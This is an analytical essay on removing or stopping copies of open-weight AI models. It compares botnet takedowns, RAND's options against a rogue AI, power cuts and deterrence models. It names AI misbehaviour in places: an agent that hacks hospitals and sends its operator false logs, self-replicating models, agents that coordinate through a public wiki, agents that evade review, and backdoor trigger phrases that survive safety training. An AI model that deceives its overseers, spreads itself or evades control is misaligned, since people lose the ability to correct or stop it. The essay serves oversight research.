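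A developer could publish a model more confidently if its safeguards were hard to remove. Ordinary safety training is not hard to remove, as testers found with Zhipu's model. Several research groups have tried to train models so that later retraining does not restore a dangerous ability. A team led by Rishub Tamirisa reported in August 2024 that its method withstood thousands of steps of retraining. A few months later, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat the method.

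Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment published in August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models contained much less knowledge of the subject, with no noticeable loss elsewhere, and were resistant to retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. However, they could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt.

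That retraining would take an attacker little computing. At six operations per weight per fragment, it takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 chip, which would cost under $20 at Hyperstack's rate of $2 an hour. The experiment did not establish how much more an attacker would have to spend, though the text and the expertise to choose it are probably harder to get than the chip. A frontier model would cost more to retrain, but it might be better at inferring what its developer had removed.

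Filtering is much harder for hacking than for biology. A programming assistant has to recognise insecure code to fix it, and the same knowledge helps an attacker. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks, so that publishing the weights is safer. If these measures also make the models worse at programming, programmers will choose a competitor's model.

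Developers can also test what an attacker could do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such retraining is a stricter test than running the weights without filters, and any rule on release should probably require it.

A big advantage of safeguards in the weights over a recall is that every copy and most derivatives carry them, so no one has to find the copies. But a developer can filter out only the dangers it has thought of. For example, limiting K3.1 Pro's knowledge of viruses would not help if the model turned out to delete records of its mistakes.

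In principle, a developer could also train an off switch into the weights, for example by teaching the model to stop working whenever it reads a secret phrase. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that hidden triggers of this kind can survive later safety training. An overseer could post the phrase on websites that misbehaving agents were likely to visit, and stop many of them without knowing where they ran. But a vandal who learned the phrase could use it to stop a hospital's assistant. The phrase would also probably work only once, because the people running the agents could filter it out as soon as they knew it.

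## Botnet takedowns as a test of removing scattered software

Police have sent removal commands to software on thousands of strangers' computers, though that software was malicious and much simpler than an AI model. The computers were part of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge, to send spam, steal passwords or install other malicious programs. Botnet takedowns are the best-documented attempts to disable software on machines with many owners. Their effects are also unusually easy to measure, because infected machines regularly contact a server, and whoever controls that server can count them.

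### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows that let attackers run code on other people's computers. Four weeks later an unknown author released Conficker, a program that used the flaw to spread by itself. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Millions more ran counterfeit copies of Windows and could not get it.

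Infected machines received their instructions through internet domain names. Every day, each machine used the date to calculate a list of 250 random-looking names and tried to contact them. The malware's author could calculate the list in advance, register one of the names and leave instructions there. But researchers could calculate the same list, and a volunteer group of software companies, academics and domain registries began registering or blocking the names first. The group pointed the names it registered at its own server, called a sinkhole, which recorded the machines that contacted it.

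The author responded in February 2009 with a new version and installed it on nearly a million of the infected machines. From 1 April, the new version calculated 50,000 names a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The author still needed only one of them, so blocking 99.9% of the names would have left 50 open every day. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. It had no legal power, so it depended on cooperation from national registries and from ICANN, which coordinates domain names.

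The group blocked most of the names, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought it had kept the author from controlling the botnet. That view slightly overstates the group's success, because infected machines could also pass files directly to one another. In April 2009 the author used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them.

The group that held Conficker's domain names could not use them to remove the worm, because it accepted only files digitally signed by its author. Owners had to clean their own machines, and did so slowly. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group cut the botnet off. In the median country, the share of infections left after t weeks was about e^(−0.009t). This is a fall of 37% a year, so half the infections lasted longer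 than about 18 months.

Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that national programmes in Australia, Germany and Ireland to help people clean their computers made a difference. They suggest that some internet providers saw little reason to clean up a botnet that no longer received commands. The neglected machines were still dangerous because other criminals could use them too. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 also carried GameOver Zeus, a program for stealing banking details. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining machines "might remain infected forever".

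### Emotet

Police got further with Emotet because they captured the servers that controlled it. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States.

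Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world. In late January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of this network from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Infected computers already downloaded updates from the servers, so police replaced the update with their own file. The file made each computer report to a police server instead of the criminals' and contained an uninstaller set to run at 1pm on 25 April by the computer's own clock.

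Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, thought the three-month delay might give administrators time to investigate and look for other infections. Administrators had good reason to look, because the police file did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had installed.

By mid-April Germany's federal police, the BKA, had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its own servers, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The 1.6 million figure is far higher, but it includes every computer seen over more than nine months, even those whose owners had since cleaned them.

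The BKA described the operation as part of a criminal investigation and said it had to redirect the machines to seize evidence and to identify victims so that they could clean their systems. This justifies redirecting the machines better than it justifies deleting something from them. The FBI was careful to note in its affidavit that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had put the file on the servers, but American computers still downloaded it.

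Emotet began sending infected emails again on November 15, 2021, after almost ten months without new activity (Duncan, 2021, *Emotet Returns*). G DATA (2021), a German security company, concluded that the police had apparently destroyed the old botnet for good, and that the operators were building a new one with the help of another botnet, TrickBot. Security companies had disabled 94% of TrickBot's core servers in a takedown in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) found that it had over 140,000 victims in the next 11 months.

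By March 2022 the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). That was well short of its former size. The uninstaller seems to have worked, but it could not stop the operators from emailing new victims.

### PlugX

Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government, used a version of the PlugX program to steal information from governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents. This version had a built-in command that made it delete itself. The French security company Sekoia found the controlling server in September 2023, and French police had control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia had reported in April that at least 90,000 internet addresses a day were still contacting the server.

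The FBI tested the delete command and confirmed that it did not interfere with a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. It then asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for permission to use it. The court issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It does not report how many the FBI missed, but a computer that stayed offline throughout those months would have kept PlugX.

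Most owners did not know their computers had PlugX, and the FBI did not tell them before deleting it. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the hackers might have changed their methods if the operation had become known. The FBI informed owners afterwards through their internet providers, and The Record reported that the court let officials delay the public announcement until January. TechTarget calls such removals a common practice for the FBI. In April 2021, for example, the FBI deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft email servers without the owners' consent.

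### What a downloaded model lacks

Botnet operators need a command channel to control other people's computers. Authorities exploited that need in each takedown, but how much they could do depended on the channel. They could block most orders to Conficker but could not issue their own. Emotet-infected machines installed any update the botnet's servers supplied, and PlugX would delete itself on command from whoever controlled its server.

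A copy of Kimi K3 running on someone's home computer has no connection to Moonshot or anyone else like the one between a botnet's software and its operators, so an overseer has no server to seize and no update to replace. The overseer also can't count the copies the way researchers counted Conficker's.

The programs people use to run models are a partial exception, because some of them update themselves. The maker of a popular one could send out a version that blocks a particular model file. This would probably stop people who chose the program for convenience. Others could keep the old version or switch to another program, and a derivative with a different hash would still load.

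Such an update could also do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The FBI could test its PlugX command thoroughly because it did only one small thing, but nobody could test in advance what would happen to every business whose AI model suddenly failed to load.

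Their size makes large models easier to find than botnet software. A computer's owner can overlook a small malicious program for years, but not a model as large as K3, which few ordinary computers could run anyway. A small model on a laptop is much easier to hide than a large one.

The most important difference between removing a botnet and removing an open-weight model is the attitude of the computers' owners. Hardly anyone would go to court to keep the PlugX malware, so a judge could approve its removal without hearing from the owners. People who run an open-weight model chose to install it, and most of them obtained it lawfully. If police broke into their computers to delete it, they could sue, disconnect the machines, or restore the model from a backup the same day.

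Removal can also be easier when owners know they have the software. Conficker lasted so long partly because its victims didn't know they had it or didn't care. A hospital that learns of a dangerous fault in its model has staff who can remove the model and a strong reason to do so. Removing a model is therefore probably easier than botnet takedowns suggest when businesses are willing to help, and harder when people are determined to keep it.

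### AI agents on hijacked computers

The comparison with botnets is closest when an AI model is running on a computer whose owner does not want it there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which open-weight models copied themselves to other machines. If this happened outside a laboratory, the owners of those machines would be victims, and a court could approve a clean-up as readily as one did for PlugX. But a copy with its own weights and instructions would not need to contact a server for orders, so police would have to find each machine and get into it some other way.

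Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thought a botnet of agents could do billions of dollars of damage. Ortutay quotes sceptics, who point out that the agents in recent incidents were pursuing goals that people had set. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, blamed very lax security in the test environments. Even if the sceptics are right about where the goals came from, an agent that spreads to carry out a badly worded instruction is no easier to remove than one with its own aims.

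Agents that work together need some way to communicate. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had used a public wiki as a message board. The operator of such a site can close it, which would make coordination harder until the agents found another. The agents would all keep running in the meantime, much as Conficker stayed on a million machines that no longer received orders.

### Shutting down the internet

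Governments might consider much cruder measures if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer chose options that could in theory work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

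One is to shut down the internet. It has no central switch, because engineers designed it to route traffic around failures. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- **Disabling the directory that turns names into numerical addresses.** This looks the most feasible, because 12 organisations run the main directory servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
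- **Withdrawing the routes that connect large networks.** The US government would need control of nearly all the biggest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

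Any of these would badly disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the machinery that runs power and water systems. Vermeer expects that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. They would also lack the kind of connection German police used to distribute the Emotet uninstaller.

The second option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take roughly 150 of them. The effect is uncertain because buildings block part of the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls cuts its strength tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the surrounding power grid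 failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needed, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunter program could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen computing power. But the restrictions that kept the hunter program under human control might also make it too weak to succeed. It would also have to break into each machine, whereas the police delivered their file through Emotet's own updates.

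Open weights make all three options less effective. A copy on a disconnected disk would survive an internet shutdown, and a hunter program could not reach it. It might well survive a pulse too, and somebody could load it again once power returned. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan their response together in advance, and that preventing such a crisis matters most because no reliable remedy exists.

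### Cutting the power

Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the electricity to a data centre. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) considered that option for the United States in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* and found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because data centres that lost grid power in two recent incidents kept running on backup power.

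The main example is a closed model that a mid-sized firm has licensed, retrained for hacking and installed on rented machines in a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The model's developer can't stop it, because the licence gave the developer no control over the machines. The firm and the data centre could stop it, but at first neither knows that it should.

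Power cuts suit this case because the agent runs on hardware that investigators can identify. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before officials find it and issue an order.

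## How much collective sanction remains

Cutting the power to a data centre stops every copy of a model inside it once the backup supply runs out, but copies elsewhere keep running. Other ways of stopping AI systems have very different limits. The table compares the main methods, including three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Who acts | What they reach | How fast | What survives | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
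| Fable 5 withdrawal | Anthropic, under a US order | Every customer's access | Hours | The weights, in Anthropic's hands | Removal, then correction |
| 24-hour key (hypothetical) | The vendor | Every connected site | 12 to 24 hours | Any leaked, unencrypted weights | Removal |
| LLaMA takedowns | Hosting sites, at Meta's request | Files on those sites | About a day on GitHub | Saved copies and torrents | Removal of downloads |
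| Ending a Llama licence | Meta, then a court | One known user | Weeks to years if the user refuses | Anonymous users' copies | Deterrence |
| Order to stop K3.1 Pro on American clouds (hypothetical) | The US government and cloud companies | Use on those clouds | The same day for hosts that sell access | Private clusters and foreign clouds | Denial of resources |
| Replacing Chinese models at DoorDash | DoorDash | Its own products | Almost at once to six months | Everyone else's copies | Removal |
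| EU recall of K3.1 Pro (hypothetical) | The European Commission, through Moonshot | Moonshot's service, its download page and contracted hosts | Depends on Moonshot | Independent copies and most derivatives | Removal and correction |
| Conficker | Volunteers | Commands to infected machines | Weeks | Nearly a million infections after six years | Denial of resources |
| Emotet | Authorities in eight countries | More than 50,000 systems | Three months | The operators, who rebuilt it | Removal |
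| PlugX | The FBI, with French help | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Five months | Computers that stayed offline | Removal |

In most of these cases, the overseer needs someone else's cooperation, and many copies survive. Only the licence works mainly through deterrence, and it may be the slowest method.

### A thousand misbehaving copies

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 running copies of one open-weight model start ignoring their instructions on the same day. The developer runs 600 of them on its own servers and stops those all at once. Independent hosts run another 300, and an overseer can get them to stop 50 a day. The last 100 run on private machines that the overseer cannot find. The number still running falls to 400 immediately and to 100 after six days, then stays there.

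If hosts run H copies, private machines run P, and the overseer removes c hosted copies a day, then P + H − ct copies remain after t days, until only the P private copies are left. Putting more pressure on hosts raises c but doesn't reduce P.

How long the copies run matters as well as how many there are. If the overseer stops 50 copies a day, the 300 copies with hosts run for an average of three days each, or 900 copy-days in total. The 100 private copies reach the same total after nine days and keep running. If the overseer doubled its pace to 100 a day, it would prevent 450 copy-days of misbehaviour, but the private copies would add another 450 in four and a half days.

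### Removing every copy or reducing use

Suppose instead that the overseer finds all 1,000 copies and has a 99% chance of removing each one, independently of the others. On average, ten will survive. The chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A 95% chance of removing them all would require a failure rate of at most about one in 20,000 per copy. Nobody has shown that any of the botnet operations came near that rate.

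Reducing a model's use is much easier if a few hosting companies account for most of it. If five companies host 90% of its use, ordering those five to stop cuts use by 90% until users move to other hosts.

Hosting might be that concentrated for a model as large as K3, but smaller models are much more scattered. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that ran open-weight models through Ollama and were exposed to the public internet. Some were observed only once, while the 13% observed more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, so an overseer could deal with most of the activity by clearing only those machines. But there are about 23,000 of them, and clearing 50 a day would take 15 months.

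Those figures indicate only roughly how much the machines were used. They measure how often a machine was reachable, and a machine that is always online may do very little work. The scans also missed every machine behind a firewall, and those machines probably hold most of the private copies that an overseer would worry about.

### How quickly survivors recover

If ten copies survive a removal and their number doubles every week, they return to 1,000 in log2(100) weeks, or about 6.6. If only one survives, it takes about ten weeks. Cutting the number of survivors by a factor of ten therefore gains the overseer only about 3.3 weeks.

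Repeating the removal works better. If copies double every week, an overseer who removes slightly more than half of them every week will keep the number falling, which is far less demanding than a 99% success rate. This works only if the overseer can reach the new copies. In the earlier example, the 100 private copies would grow to 1,000 in 3.3 weeks, no matter how quickly the hosts removed theirs.

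Later rounds may also go worse than the first, because the surviving copies are likely to be the ones that were hardest to find, and they may have learned from the earlier attempt. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models harmful collective activity among AI agents, cites an experiment in which agents that got feedback on a failed attempt to cheat were more likely to evade the next review.

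The Mozi botnet is an example of malicious software that lasted long after an attempt to remove it. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and other cheap connected devices, and each infected device looked for new victims and sent them the program. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that deleted it. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but Mozi had clearly not died out. The update didn't repair the weaknesses that had let the program in, and many of the devices will never get a repair from their makers.

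Surviving copies do not always multiply. Infections by the Conficker worm declined after volunteers cut it off, and most copies of an AI model do not spread by themselves. Running a thousand copies of K3 would take at least 12,000 Nvidia H200 chips, so weekly doubling is much more plausible for a model that runs on a laptop.

A group of survivors might also be too small to recover. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adapts a model of animal populations to AI agents that work together to get resources. Larger groups can do more and therefore grow faster, so a group must exceed a critical size to grow at all. As an invented example, if a group of n agents grew by (n − 100)/10% a week, a group of 1,000 would grow by 90% in the first week, while ten survivors would shrink by 9%. The overseer could then prevent a recovery by getting the number below 100 and keeping it there.

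Nobody could safely rely on a group of agents being too small to recover without knowing the critical size, which is probably smaller for more capable agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* points out that agents may recruit AI systems that are already running, so the group can also grow without copying itself. An overseer who counted only the surviving copies of one model could wrongly conclude that the group was too small to recover.

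### When numbers protect

Large numbers of misbehaving copies also weaken deterrence. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a study of crime control, describes how human offenders, "like prey animals, find safety in numbers", because the authorities can punish only so many at once. Each offence therefore carries less risk when offences are common, so both high and low crime rates sustain themselves. The same town with the same police could settle into either state.

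In Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If only Al breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15, so he does better to obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished, so the expected penalty is $7.50. Al knows that Bob will follow his lead, so both break the rule. If the authorities could punish two people, both would obey and nobody would pay a penalty.

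The same reasoning applies to copies of a model if AI systems respond to threats, which the example doesn't establish. Suppose n copies deviate, the overseer can stop K of them before they get what they want, and a copy that is stopped loses s times what it stands to gain. Each copy has a K/n chance of being stopped, so deviating is worth the risk once n is greater than sK. With K = 50 and s = 1.5, as in Al and Bob's case, that takes more than 75 copies.

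In the example of 1,000 copies, acting in large numbers protects only the 300 with independent hosts. It makes no difference to the 600 that the developer can stop in one act, or to the 100 that the overseer cannot find. It protects the 300 only if they can achieve their aim quickly. If all 300 try an hour-long task on the same day, each has at most a one in six chance of being stopped before it finishes, but the overseer will have stopped all of them before they finish anything that takes a week.

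A central switch could also restrain copies that it does not control. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd of 100 potential rioters with thresholds from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. Suppose the crowd is made up of copies instead, and a switch can stop 60 of them, chosen at random, but not the other 40. The 60 never join because the switch would stop them at once, and the cascade ends at the first copy that stays out. Five or more copies therefore deviate only if the switch controls none of the five with the lowest thresholds, and the chance of that is roughly 0.4^5, or about 1%.

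But such results are fragile. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people riot if the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the thresholds, is 12, but virtually everyone does if it is 13. A developer could measure a model's average reluctance to misbehave very accurately and still fail to predict what a large group of its derivatives would do.

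In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko consider people who join spontaneously. One person joining on impulse can restart a riot that had stalled because nobody was willing to join a single rioter. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an occasional copy could act out of character in the same way.

Kleiman's remedy needs no extra capacity. The authorities announce that they will punish Al if both men break the rule. Al then obeys, and Bob obeys too because he is now certain to be punished if he doesn't. In theory this works with a ranked list of any length. An overseer could try it on hosting companies by publishing the order in which it will pursue them, since companies keep track of such announcements and have assets to lose. It would not work on people with private copies, because whoever is at the top of the list has to be certain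 of punishment.

### Copies that fail together

The one-in-23,000 chance of removing every copy assumes that each removal succeeds or fails independently. If the copies are instead so alike that a method works on either all of them or none, with a 99% chance of working, the average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that none survives is 99%. The remaining 1% is the chance that all 1,000 survive, an outcome that is practically impossible if the removals are independent.

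Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however it counted them, and that 48% of machines used the same compressed format. This uniformity spreads flaws widely, but it could also help an overseer whose method exploits a shared flaw. It would help much less against people who had deliberately altered their copies.

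Similar copies may also misbehave at the same time, which is when limited enforcement works worst. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports an experiment in which three agents shared a resource with room for one. If each had tried to use it at random a third of the time, two or more would have collided in 7 of 27 cases, or 25.9%. Most groups of AI models did worse than that, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they reasoned alike and acted together. The paper notes that differences in the agents' assigned personalities may explain part of the gap between large and small models. Similarly, an overseer who can stop 50 copies a day could not stop them all if 300 independently decided to act on the same day.

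A group of agents does not always behave like many copies of one agent, though. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* tries to reproduce the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face. A model with interchangeable agents did not produce the incident's 32-hour plateau under any of the settings tried. The plateau appeared only when the agents' beliefs differed, and it came from the agents with the most extreme beliefs. Even copies with identical weights can form different beliefs if they have read different messages, so an overseer who tests one copy may learn little about the few that most affect the group.

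### Punishing the wrong copy

An overseer also has to know which copies misbehaved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and several small open ones, and an agent connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

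Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty that falls on another AI will not deter the one that did wrong. Deterrence depends on how much misbehaving raises an AI's risk of being penalized. If an overseer stops 80% of guilty copies and 30% of innocent ones, misbehaving adds only 50 percentage points to a copy's risk.

Finding the responsible people is difficult too. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the machines it found, depending on the method. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind it emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

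An overseer that only wants to remove misbehaving copies can avoid the problem by stopping every copy, guilty or not, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a blanket shutdown is a poor deterrent. If a few copies misbehave and the others expect to be switched off too, the others have nothing to lose by joining in. To deter misbehaviour as well as end it, a developer must be able to stop some copies and leave others running, or to act before the others can respond.

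Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents easier to punish by having them act through "algorithmic corporations". Humans would own these corporations and AI agents would run them. The corporations would hold the agents' money and computing power. A court could then fine a corporation, which would give its agents a reason to keep out bad partners. This would give the law some leverage over an AI that has to buy what it needs, but much less over a copy that already has a private machine to run on.

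### Is partial reach enough?

People who think partial reach is enough usually have in mind harm that adds up across copies, such as fraud or harassment. If half the copies stop, roughly half the harm does. Kleiman similarly thinks that nobody can punish every crime, and that concentrating on a few chosen targets achieves far more than spreading the same effort evenly.

The opposing view is that a collective sanction can fail even if only a few capable copies remain, because some harms take only one successful attempt. If each remaining copy has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe before anyone stops it, the chance that at least one does so rises with the number of copies, just as the chance of a leak rises with the number of sites that hold a closed model.

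| Copies left | Chance of catastrophe if q is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe if q is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |

In the earlier example, the overseer reduced the number of copies from 1,000 to 100. That helps greatly if each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, but hardly at all if each has a one-in-ten chance. The disagreement is therefore largely about how capable a single copy is.

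Removing only some copies of a model works only if a single copy is unlikely to do the worst harm by itself, users don't switch copies faster than the overseer can follow, and the remaining copies multiply slowly enough for repeated removals to keep up. These conditions probably hold for most misuse of current models by ordinary people, who tend to use what is easy to install. But the attacks on South Korea's banks suggest that a single attacker who can download a model may be enough to break into 16 financial firms, and cutting the model's use by 90% would help little if that attacker was in the remaining 10%.

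Surviving copies are a threat only if at least one is capable enough to do harm or recover, and has hardware to run on and time to act. Hardware is the most doubtful of these conditions for the largest models and the least doubtful for small ones. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, the evaluation group METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of self-replicating agents. METR has since lowered the priority of one of its tests for this threat.

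Time matters to both views. If q, each copy's chance of causing harm in a given week, is one in a thousand, 100 copies produce a risk of about 10% in the first week and 63% over ten weeks. Partial removal then delays the harm more than it prevents it. The delay is useful mainly if banks and hospitals use it to repair their systems.

Surviving copies matter more when the sanction itself does more harm. Switching off the 600 copies on the developer's servers only inconveniences their users, so it is worth doing even if 100 others keep running. By contrast, Vermeer concludes that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse attack would be extremely counterproductive if a rogue AI could recover from shielded machines or backups, because people would have wrecked the computers and power supplies they needed to fight it.
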